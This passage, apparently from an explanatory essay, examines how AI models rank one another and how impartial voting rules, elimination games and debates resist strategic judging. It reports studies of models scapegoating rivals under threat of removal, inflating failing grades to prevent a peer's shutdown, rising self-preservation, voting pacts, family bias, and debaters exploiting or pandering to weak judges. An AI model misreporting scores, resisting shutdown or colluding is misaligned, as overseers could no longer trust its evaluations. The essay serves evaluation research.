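Alon and colleagues conjectured that a better rule could guarantee half of the top vote count. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) found one, the permutation rule. It considers the models one at a time in random order and keeps a provisional leader. For each new model, it counts the votes from models earlier in the order, except the current leader. If that count at least equals the leader's, the new model takes the lead. The old leader can no longer win, so any vote it cast for the new leader can then be added to the new leader's count.

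The models might come up in the order D, C, A, E, B, F. D leads first with no votes, and C then replaces it, also with none. A has D's vote and replaces C, whose vote for A then counts, giving A two. E has no votes and drops out. B has E's vote, but A's vote for B doesn't count while A leads, so B falls short with one. F has no votes, so A wins. A model's vote counts only once that model can no longer win, so eliminated participants have no interest in lying, as *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) puts it.

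The guarantee of one half follows from the random order. On average, half of the most popular model's supporters come before it. The winner always has the highest count that any model received from those before it, so on average it has at least half as many votes as the most popular model.

No impartial rule can guarantee more if voters may abstain. When two models vote for each other, one of them has at most a 50% chance of winning. If that model withdraws its vote, it becomes the only one with any votes, but its chance of winning is still at most 50% because the rule is impartial.

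Over all 720 possible orders, the permutation rule picks A 55% of the time and never picks a model without votes.

| Rule | A (3 votes) wins | B (2 votes) wins | C (1 vote) wins | D, E or F (0 votes) wins | Winner's average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count, honest votes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Permutation rule | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0% | 2.43 |
| Partition rule | 42% | 32% | 15% | 12% | 2.03 |
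| Random draw | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 1.00 |

Later work found that the permutation rule performs better than its worst case suggests. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves a guarantee of two thirds when every participant nominates exactly one other. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* shows that the guarantee approaches three quarters when the most popular candidate has very many votes. A peer ranking of a dozen models has far fewer votes than that.

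These guarantees concern only votes, so if the voters are poor judges, an impartial rule will still pick a model that poor judges like. The rules also don't help much against voters who work together. Alon and colleagues show that a rule that withstands even two colluding members can do little better than a random draw. This limit matters when one company enters several models.

### From one winner to a full ranking

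A leaderboard has to rank all of the models, which is harder to do impartially. Jurors can still influence their own rank if the leaderboard runs the partition rule on every question, with a new jury each time, and ranks the models by their wins. Each round is impartial because a juror cannot win the round it judges, but the juror can give the win to a weak model instead of a close rival, which leaves the rival with one fewer win in the final table.

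A full ranking is harder to make impartial because places are relative. A rule that picks one winner can ignore the votes of models still in contention, but in a full ranking every model is always in contention for some place. A ranking is impartial only if a model's ballot never changes how many models finish above it. With only two models, neither ballot can affect the ranking.

One way to meet the condition is to split the models into two halves, have each half rank the other, and interleave the two lists in a fixed pattern, with a coin toss to decide which list supplies first place. A model's vote then affects only the order within the other half, so it can't change the model's own place. However, the combined ranking is less accurate. With 12 models, the two best land in the same half 45% of the time, and the second-best then finishes third or fourth, however clearly the judges prefer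 it to the other ten.

The simplest impartial option is to use judges that are not in the ranking. That gives up peer ranking, and the outside judges may have favourites of their own. Choosing a group of winners is a reasonable compromise, because the partition rule loses less as the number of winners grows. It might suit a ranker who only needs a shortlist, though placement still matters for a model that just misses the list.

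### How people judge their competitors

Whether impartiality is worth its drawbacks depends on how much judges would otherwise cheat. The best experimental evidence comes from human judges. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) cites a 2016 randomised experiment by Balietti and colleagues, in which participants scored competitors' work. The experimenters detected manipulation by comparing these scores with an honest reference. When judges give scores, the best selfish strategy is to give every competitor the lowest mark.

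That strategy fails when each judge has to rank competitors, because putting one of them last moves another up. Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether people could find a better strategy. They gave 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University a game with 20 players, each with a secret value from 1 to 20 that stood for the quality of their work. Each player saw the values of four others and ranked them. The rankings were combined by Borda count, which awards points by position. The students were told to manipulate their rankings to improve their own final place.

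In the first round, about half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which on average gains nothing. By the fourth round, 96% were putting their closest rivals last and harmless players first. For example, a student with value 10 who had to rank players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2 would put the 2 first, then the 16, the 7 and finally the 12. This strategy helped players wherever they stood in the true order as long as everyone else was honest, which was the case in the first four rounds because the other players were truthful bots.

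In the fifth round, the students played against each other. The researchers could not classify the answers of 18 of the 55 students. Of the other 37, most kept the same strategy, but 16% tried to exploit it.

The students were told to cheat, so the experiment shows how quickly people can learn to mark down rivals but not how many would do so unprompted. Stelmakh and colleagues chose this design because they expected many people in a real class to stay honest for ethical reasons.

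They also built a statistical test for manipulation, which checks whether judges' rankings help their own work more than would be expected by chance. In trials based on the fourth round, the test detected the manipulation 100% of the time when given the true order of the players, but 1% of the time without it. Leaderboard operators rarely know the true order, since the leaderboard is meant to estimate it.

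The test would also be awkward to use on AI models because it relies on a judge's honest mistakes being unrelated to the judge's own work. When a model marks down correct answers to questions it got wrong, the test could wrongly flag these honest mistakes as strategic.

Some institutions accept the risk. The US National Science Foundation ran a trial in which grant applicants reviewed and ranked each other's randomly assigned proposals. The trial shows that a major funder thought the arrangement workable, but it doesn't show that applicants judged their competitors honestly. Stelmakh and colleagues note that impartial rules have drawbacks even when everyone is honest, because they use the reviews less efficiently and reviewers may put in less effort. Many conferences therefore do without them.

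### Models with something at stake

There is little direct evidence of AI models marking down rivals. The closest is an experiment in *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, proposed answers to a shared task after reading that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In one version, they voted after each round on whose proposal was worst, and the majority's choice was eliminated.

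Another language model then read the reasons the voters gave and scored them for scapegoating, which Ma and colleagues define as deliberately judging opponents harshly to save oneself. The average score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on persuasive essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research proposals. Stated ambition to win rose even more steeply.

These figures describe what the models wrote, not whether their votes were false. Each elimination also leaves fewer models, so by the third round a voter has few others to blame. The votes look fairly honest. A model voting only to survive would try to eliminate its strongest rival, but the group usually eliminated Claude Opus 4 first and Grok 4 second. Ma and colleagues note that the results fit the models' order on Arena, and conclude that the votes mainly reflected the quality of the proposals.

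A judge in a peer ranking loses nothing by marking down a rival. *neuralFOMO* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which a model can lose points of its own by holding a peer back. One of its games offers four ways to allocate points to the model and its peer: 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. The first gives the model the most points, while the last gives it the biggest lead but leaves it with a negative score. Leaderboards reward being ahead of rivals, so games like this could help identify judges that need watching, but choosing between payoffs is still quite different from giving an answer a false score.

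In other experiments, models misreported scores in the opposite direction, to protect a peer. In the basic "peer preservation" test, a model grades another AI agent's work, which is bad enough to fail, and learns that a low grade will lead to the agent's shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* repeated earlier experiments on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and confirmed that graders sometimes inflate the result. They did so more for agents they had worked well with. With 50 runs per condition, the replication supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

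The four models tested seem reluctant to give a grade that will get anyone into trouble. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job, the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent, so loyalty among AI models is probably not the explanation.

The prospect of being shut down can also affect a model's behaviour. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models with shutdown decisions, including some based on the models' evaluations of themselves. When the context also mentioned a peer, self-preserving behaviour rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Those rates cover self-preservation in general, which may not involve giving a false score.

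None of these graders was competing with the model it graded, so their leniency does not show that models would grade rivals leniently. But the results give a practical reason to leave threats of shutdown out of a peer ranking's instructions. Scoring failing models too high distorts a ranking just as scoring good ones too low does, and whoever runs the ranking has no need to give judges a reason to do either.

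Designers of peer rankings have so far paid more attention to bias than to strategy. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank each other's unsigned answers and compared several ways of combining the rankings. The Kemeny–Young method, which looks for the order that disagrees least with the judges' pairwise preferences, matched human votes best. It still performed well when the models also ranked their own answers. But it is not impartial, because each model's ballot helps decide whether that model finishes above a close rival. A strategic judge could therefore mark down that rival, as the students did.

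None of the experiments above had the same model score the same answers twice, once as a competitor in the ranking and once as an outside judge with nothing to gain. This direct test would be inexpensive to run. If the model gave close rivals lower scores when it was competing than when it was not, that would be good evidence of marking down.

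## Winning votes by argument

Judges in PeerRank see only a model's answers, while candidates in Peer Arena also argue for votes. A vote in Peer Arena therefore doesn't show whether the model won it by doing good work or by arguing well for itself.

The Elo scale shows how the two can trade off. Suppose that persuasion simply adds to the strength that a model's work would earn:

$$\text{vote strength} = \text{work} + \text{persuasion}$$

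A model whose work is 100 points worse than a rival's would win 36% of votes on work alone. If its speeches are worth 150 points more than the rival's, it comes out 50 points ahead and wins 57%. A good argument can also help voters by pointing out a mistake they missed. How much campaigning distorts a ranking therefore depends on what the candidates have to argue about and whether voters can tell when a convincing argument is wrong.

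### Modest self-promotion in Peer Arena

In the game that Oddbit published in full, no model openly asked for votes. Claude 3 Opus, which spoke first, called the survival contest "misguided and unethical" and suggested working together, and the others agreed. The models then competed by proposing what a good model should be like and describing themselves in those terms. GPT-5.1 argued that the safest choice was the model "most oriented around its own obsolescence", and said its own design already leaned that way. The model gpt-oss-120b said the winner should be the one that does most for an open, auditable system, which it called "precisely the role I'm built to play".

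Claude 3 Opus, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120b each voted for themselves. MiniMax-M2 and GPT-5.1 voted for gpt-oss-120b, which won with three votes.

It is unclear why gpt-oss-120b won those two votes. Its plan gave every rival a job, with MiniMax-M2 handling 80% of routine queries, but GPT-5.1 also gave every rival a job and received no votes. gpt-oss-120b also offered "code, data, and model weights that anyone can inspect", although OpenAI has released its weights but not its training data. No other model disputed the claim.

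In the fourth round, Claude 3 Opus followed its own speech with speeches for the other four models, written under their names and all praising Claude. It probably failed to stop at the end of its turn, and the extra speeches didn't help, since Claude's only vote was its own. But invented endorsements in a shared transcript could mislead a voter, so whoever runs such a game should cut off each reply at the end of the speaker's turn.

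Voters' explanations from other games suggest that conduct in the discussion has some effect on votes. Oddbit's profile of GPT-5.2 lists reliability as the most common reason for praise, with 24 mentions against six for honesty, and one voter credited it with spotting a formatting error that the others had made. Some voters also valued a model's admission of weakness. One who voted for GPT-5.1, which won 51% of its games with names shown, praised it for naming its own bias towards over-formal rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned similar praise for acknowledging its confusion but won only 14%. Voters' stated reasons may not be the real causes of their votes.

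### Does it help to speak first?

Oddbit gives GPT-5.2's win rate for each place in the speaking order, which stays fixed within a game:

| Speaking position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's win rate | 82% | 45% | 44% | 56% | 67% |

The first speaker's apparently large advantage could be due to chance, because the samples are tiny. GPT-5.2 played 55 games with names shown. If these were split evenly, it played 11 in each position, and 82% would be nine wins. If it won nine of 11 games when speaking first and five of 11 when speaking second, a gap that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Picking out the highest of five win rates makes a chance result even more likely.

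The figures also don't fit GPT-5.2's overall win rate of 45%. The win rates for the five positions could average 45% only if GPT-5.2 almost always spoke second or third. Oddbit may have calculated them from a different set of games, or counted ties differently.

A much larger experiment found that speaking order had a small effect. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 four-player games in which three models received the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, received a related one. The models described their words and voted on who the impostor was. Speaking in the middle or late, rather than early, lowered an impostor's chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 1.6).

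In debates where two models take turns, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that judges instead favoured the second debater, who had already seen the first one's argument. The effect of speaking order seems to depend on the format, so we can infer little from GPT-5.2's 82% about other games, or even about other models in the same game.

### Agent Island, step by step

Elimination games give models more chances to influence the vote. In lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, models talk in public and in private and vote each other out, and the two finalists then make their cases to a jury. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses a similar format, inspired by the television show *Survivor*, and ranks the models by their wins.

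1. The program draws seven different models at random and replaces their names with codes such as PXBB.
2. In random order, each remaining player chooses another for a private talk.
3. In a new random order, each player makes a pitch to all the others for staying in the game.
4. Each remaining player votes in secret to eliminate one of the others and gives a reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and a random draw settles ties.
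5. All players, including those already out, update their memory of the game.
6. After five rounds, two players are left. Both make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

No player can vote for itself, so the self-votes that lifted GPT-5.2 in Peer Arena can't occur here. The final vote is impartial within the game, because none of the voters can still win. Voters in the elimination rounds do have a stake, because removing a strong rival helps them. But a player that votes out rivals too freely risks losing the final vote, because the players it helped to remove choose the winner.

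Murphy's sample game shows that a player can be right and still lose the vote. In the third round, PXBB said in its pitch that it and XTFR had "explicitly aligned" on what to vote against. QSZX pointed out that the two were using the same phrases and accused them of coordinating. The accusation was at least partly true by PXBB's own account, but QSZX had too few allies to survive the vote. PXBB, XTFR and a third player, ZJLW, voted QSZX out, and all three gave the accusation as a reason. PXBB went on to win the game.

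### Scoring a game with seven players

The Bradley–Terry model handles contests between two competitors. Murphy uses an extension of it, the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player a positive skill $\lambda$ and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the total skill in the game:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j \text{ in game}} \lambda_j}$$

With two players, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\lambda = e^{\xi}$. A model with a skill of 5.64 facing six opponents with a skill of 1 each would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of games. Seven equal players would each win 14%.

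Murphy estimates the skills with a Bayesian method, which starts with an assumption about each model (here, an expected skill of 1) and updates it with each result. If $S_g$ is the total skill of the seven players in game $g$, the estimate ends up roughly where

$$\lambda_i \approx \frac{1 + \text{wins of } i}{1 + \sum_{g} 1/S_g}$$

with the sum running over all the games that model $i$ played. Strong opponents make $S_g$ large, so losing to them adds little to the denominator and costs little. The two 1s come from the starting assumption, and they keep models with few games close to average. One model that lost its only game has a skill of 0.89 and stands 20th out of 49, ahead of models with more than 200 games.

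After 999 games, GPT-5.5 was well ahead. It had won 68 of its 152 games, and the 95% interval for its skill was 3.7 to 8.0. The last column of the table gives the predicted chance that GPT-5.5 would beat the model in that row in a one-on-one contest.

| Model | Rank | Skill | GPT-5.5's chance against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 5.64 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 3.10 | 64% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 2.86 | 66% |
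| Kimi K2.5 | 23 | 0.81 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42 | 0.26 | 96% |

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.2 by about 104 Elo points, and Murphy's estimates make it almost certain that GPT-5.5 is better at the game. The order of second and third place is much less certain, with about a 66% probability that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What a win in Agent Island measures

Murphy argues that the game avoids two weaknesses of tests with fixed questions. One is contamination, where questions leak into training data. The other is saturation, where the leading models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. In Agent Island, it is always possible for a new model to beat the current leader, and there is no answer key to memorise because the opponents adapt.

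Both arguments seem right but incomplete. Murphy acknowledges that the game could still saturate if new models stopped getting better at it and just traded wins. The game is also less well protected against practice than against memorisation. Murphy has published the full logs, including private talks, voting reasons and some models' reasoning, and a developer could train a model on them to play better. Murphy notes that such logs could help develop models' persuasive abilities.

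Even if the benchmark resists saturation, it is unclear what its score measures. To win, a model must find allies, avoid blame, remember promises and impress a jury of losers. Only the overall winner gets credit, so a model that loses every final scores no better than one that always leaves first. General ability surely helps with these skills, and older models such as Llama 4 Scout rank near the bottom. But the players have no outside task to complete, and Murphy does not compare the ranking with performance on one. In the final vote, jurors also lean towards finalists from their own provider, so a model's chances depend partly on which other models are playing.

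Some games at least contain a fact for the players to discover. In Werewolf, which Google added to its Game Arena in February 2026, villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the game as a test of both deceiving and detecting deception. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in Werewolf and in chess. This is consistent with general ability carrying over between games, but two models from one company are weak evidence.

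Even when a vote has a factually correct answer, the model best at finding it does not necessarily win. In Fu's impostor games, a model's position in the network of votes explained its influence best. Models better at detecting the impostor tended to do better overall, but with only nine models, the correlation of 0.61 could easily be due to chance.

### Auto-Arena's debates about a task

Voters can learn more about the candidates' work from a debate that starts with a problem to solve. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had one model write questions in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and role-play. Two other models then debated each question over three rounds, in which they answered it, criticised each other's answers and asked follow-up questions. The judges were the five highest-ranked models at the time, excluding the debaters and any models from their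 families. Each judge gave a verdict with reasons, read the other judges' verdicts, and could then revise its own before a majority vote.

One of the questions was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of LETTER. Yi-34B got it wrong, and its opponent, Claude 3 Haiku, pointed out two errors in the calculation and asked the same question about BANANA. Yi-34B made the same kind of mistake. Here the argument gave the judges real evidence about the two models' ability, because anyone can check the correct answers, 180 and 60.

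Discussion raised the rate at which two randomly chosen judges agreed from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% that Zhao and colleagues cite for human judges on another test. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. The kappa values compare each judge with the committee's final verdict, which the judge's own vote helps to decide.

Agreement isn't accuracy, since judges can also agree by copying each other's mistakes. As a check on quality, Zhao and colleagues compared Auto-Arena's ranking of nine models with the one from people's votes on Arena. The rank correlation was 0.917 for the full method, 0.883 without the judges' discussion and 0.867 without the debates. With nine models, the formula for this correlation is

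$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{120}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum of squared differences is therefore 10 for the full method, 14 without discussion and 16 without debates. Two neighbouring models swapping places can change the sum by 2, so the whole benefit of the discussion amounts to about two such swaps, and that of the debates to about three. This is encouraging, but nine models are too few to be confident of either benefit. People's votes on Arena are also not a test of truth, as the fact-checking by the Berkeley students showed.

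The judges are also ranked, so a model that rises into the top five gains a vote on its competitors' debates. It could vote against a close rival and try to persuade the other four judges to do the same. Excluding judges from the debaters' own model families does not prevent this.

### When the persuasive side is wrong

The usual argument for debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, letting candidates argue should help voters. Experiments can test this by having models argue for answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

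Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, made the test hard for the truth. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third chose between them and rated its confidence. Neither side could reply to the other. They then measured how often the false answer won, giving more weight to judgments made with high confidence:

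$$\text{weighted override rate} = \frac{\text{total confidence in wrong verdicts}}{\text{total confidence in all verdicts}}$$

Agarwal and Khanna found that small models could often persuade a judge of the same family, and sometimes left it confident in its mistake. An error rate weighted by confidence counts confident mistakes more heavily. If a judge gets three of ten verdicts wrong, with confidence 0.9 in those three and 0.6 in the other seven, its weighted error rate is 2.7/6.9, or 39%, compared with 30% unweighted. Judges did best when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. The experiment used five open models with at most 14 billion parameters and did not test two neutral answers against each other, so the judges may have made some of the same errors without being persuaded.

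In a larger and more recent experiment, both sides argued. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement, and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the subject.

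Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. When the judges heard from only one model, which argued for a true or a false statement, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the benefit seems to come from an opponent contradicting false claims. Peer Arena's candidates could have contradicted each other's false claims, but in the published game they mostly praised each other.

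The results were less encouraging for AI judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no starting belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
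| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew the answer and had little to gain from a debate. After the debates, the small model Gemma 3 4B did slightly worse than a coin toss. Debates between strong models can evidently mislead a weak judge badly, which matters for peer rankings where weak models also vote. But GPT-5.2 improved, so argument doesn't always make AI judges worse.

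Carro and colleagues also tested judges that discuss a case with each other, as in Auto-Arena. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The copies mostly moved towards the majority, whether or not it was right.

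Panels of seven judges from different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Auto-Arena's committee was also a mixture of models, so its discussions may have improved the verdicts as well as the agreement. The comparison is rough because Carro and colleagues instructed each judge in these panels to start with a true or a false belief, which a real committee isn't told to do.

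Combining human judges' separate votes worked at least as well as having the judges discuss the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% after discussion, while combining their votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65%. The difference is small, and the figures come from overlapping groups of judges.

None of this shows how judges would cope with models trained to win their votes. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Models may pander even without such training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models tended to choose the side the judge already favoured. They were more persuasive when defending what they believed, yet their arguments against their own beliefs tended to get higher marks for quality. If that preliminary result holds,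 even asking voters which candidate argued better would not show which one had persuaded them.

A leaderboard could score persuasion and truth-finding separately. In a game designed by Softmax, two advocates argue opposite sides of a case before three jurors. Each advocate holds cards with evidence and chooses which to show, and nobody knows the true answer, including the advocates. The advocates' scores depend only on the verdict:

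$$\text{advocate's score} = \frac{2 \times \text{votes for its side} - 3}{3}$$

A 3–0 win earns 1 point and a 2–1 win earns a third of a point, and the loser loses the same amount. Each juror gains a point for a correct vote and loses one for a wrong vote. An advocate that wins 3–0 for the wrong side therefore gets the top score for persuasion, while all three jurors lose a point. In Peer Arena or Agent Island, a model that beat better rivals by persuasion would be credited with a win like any other.

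## Voting in blocs: shared providers, shared tastes and weighted judges

In Agent Island's final vote, some of the five eliminated players on the jury may share a provider with a finalist. Murphy found that jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), even though codes replaced the players' names.

### Separating favouritism from popularity

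A simple count of votes would not show favouritism, because OpenAI's models are good at the game and get votes from everybody. Murphy therefore kept only games whose finalists came from different companies and recorded two observations per juror, one for each finalist. That gave 3,601 observations, or about 1,800 votes. The regression has the form

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_{p(j)} + \beta\, s_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

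where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if juror $i$ voted for finalist $j$ and 0 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two share a provider, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unexplained remainder. Each provider has its own baseline $\alpha$, which is the share of votes its finalists get from other companies' jurors. Suppose OpenAI's finalists win 60% of the votes from other companies' jurors and 70% from OpenAI's own. The baseline absorbs the 60%, and only the remaining 10 points count towards $\beta$.

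Murphy also estimated a separate $\beta$ for each provider with enough data:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from its own jurors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | +10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | +7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. Google's is larger than the overall average, so its high p-value probably reflects too little data rather than impartial jurors. All the figures slightly overstate how far jurors lean compared with a neutral juror, because the comparison group includes jurors from the opponent's company, who lean the other way.

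A lean of this size can decide games. If two finalists are evenly matched and one OpenAI juror votes for the OpenAI finalist 65.7% of the time instead of 50%, that finalist wins 56% of the time. With two such jurors, it wins 62% of the time, equivalent to a lead of more than 80 Elo points.

This is a problem for Murphy's ranking, which gives each model a single skill score. The ranking uses the Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that the ratio between two models' chances of winning is the same whoever else is in the game. But if jurors favour models from their own company, a model does better in games that include more of them. OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models, so its finalists faced jurors from their own company more often than finalists from a company with one or two entries. Part of GPT-5.5's skill score may therefore reflect which other models were in its games. Murphy acknowledges the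 problem, but the published ranking does not correct for it.

### Pacts between players

The regression can't show why jurors favour relatives. They might be acting on a deliberate alliance or recognising a relative's style. Or similar training might have given them the same tastes and blind spots, in which case they could favour relatives without identifying them.

Models can form alliances. In Murphy's sample game, ZJLW asked XTFR to "ally up" before anyone had made a pitch, and the two agreed not to vote against each other. FDDZ and QSZX had a similar pact. By the third round, FDDZ was treating ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB as a bloc, and it voted against ZJLW to protect QSZX.

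No evidence links these pacts to the companies that made the models, though. ZJLW and XTFR made theirs before either had seen the other play. Pacts could also be short-lived, since XTFR eventually voted ZJLW out. A pact based on a shared company would require the models to recognize each other's prose, and the models in *Know Thyself?* mostly could not recognize even their own. A company could train its models to signal each other with an agreed phrase, but there is no sign that any has. A partial check would be to count in the game logs how often players choose models from their own company for private talks, and compare that with chance.

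### Family bias among judges

Experiments with model judges, which have no alliances, provide better evidence on style and taste. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so self-preference could not affect the results.

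They measure this bias by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge, as Murphy's baselines do. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The overall figure was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), and controlling for people's blind judgments of the same answers did not reduce it. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is misleading here, because its results correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. It gave a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and −0.4 for Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

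Awuni and colleagues found little sign that judges respond to a recognisable style. A measure of general similarity in style and meaning did not predict support, although it would miss habits such as heavy use of lists. The predictability of the text mattered much more. A judge typically assigned each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 50% when the answer came from another model in its own family, and 25% when it came from a different family. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a shared idea of a good answer could make the text both more predictable and more appealing.

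The evidence for family bias is mixed. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores with human ratings of 5,364 answers. Its regression estimated a judge's bias towards its own answers separately from its bias towards those of related models, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

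*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for models from the judge's own family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how neural networks work, but its figures are more mixed after adjusting for how strict each judge was. On description quality, the GPT judge scored Gemini 0.12 above GPT and the Gemini judge scored it 0.09 above, so neither judge favoured its own family. On task accuracy, the same gaps were 0.12 and 0.23, which suggests that at least one judge favoured its own family.

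Family bias is common but not universal, and it doesn't appear consistently in any particular company's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured models from its own family in *Play Favorites*, while Anthropic's jurors showed the weakest family bias in Agent Island.

### Shared mistakes

A judge can also favour a related model because both make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, errors matched 60% of the time. The rate was 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and nearly 7 points higher on a second leaderboard with 349 models.

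Kim and colleagues found that these shared mistakes led judges without an answer key to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Judges also favor similar models from other companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models' answers agreed than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. They then had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice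 version.

Shared training is therefore the best-supported of the three causes, though the evidence is indirect because a final vote in Agent Island has no correct answer and none of these experiments used its jurors. Similar tastes would bias votes even without a pact or recognition, and removing names would not change those tastes.

Shared mistakes also make a large panel less informative than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies classify how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 examples that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges is roughly

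$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 examples, where independent errors would predict less than one.

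People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on examples where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9.

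### What a bloc can gain

The effect of a bloc on a peer ranking is easy to calculate. Suppose $b$ of the $K$ judges are related, and each adds $u$ points to its relatives' scores and takes $d$ points off everybody else's. A peer score averages $K-1$ judges, so

$$\text{gain of a bloc member} = \frac{(b-1)\,u}{K-1}, \qquad \text{loss of an outsider} = \frac{b\,d}{K-1}$$

For three related models among 12, with $u = d = 1$, each member gains 2/11, or 0.18 points, and each outsider loses 3/11, or 0.27. This puts the bloc 0.45 points ahead of equally good rivals. If the members only overrate each other by half a point and rate the other models fairly, each still gains 0.09 points. A gain of that size would have been enough to swap second and third place in Caura's July run of PeerRank.

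A company can increase the effect by entering more models. The next table shows the effect for different numbers of related models, with nine outside models and $u = d = 1$ as before.

| Related models | All judges | Gain of a member | Loss of an outsider | Total shift |
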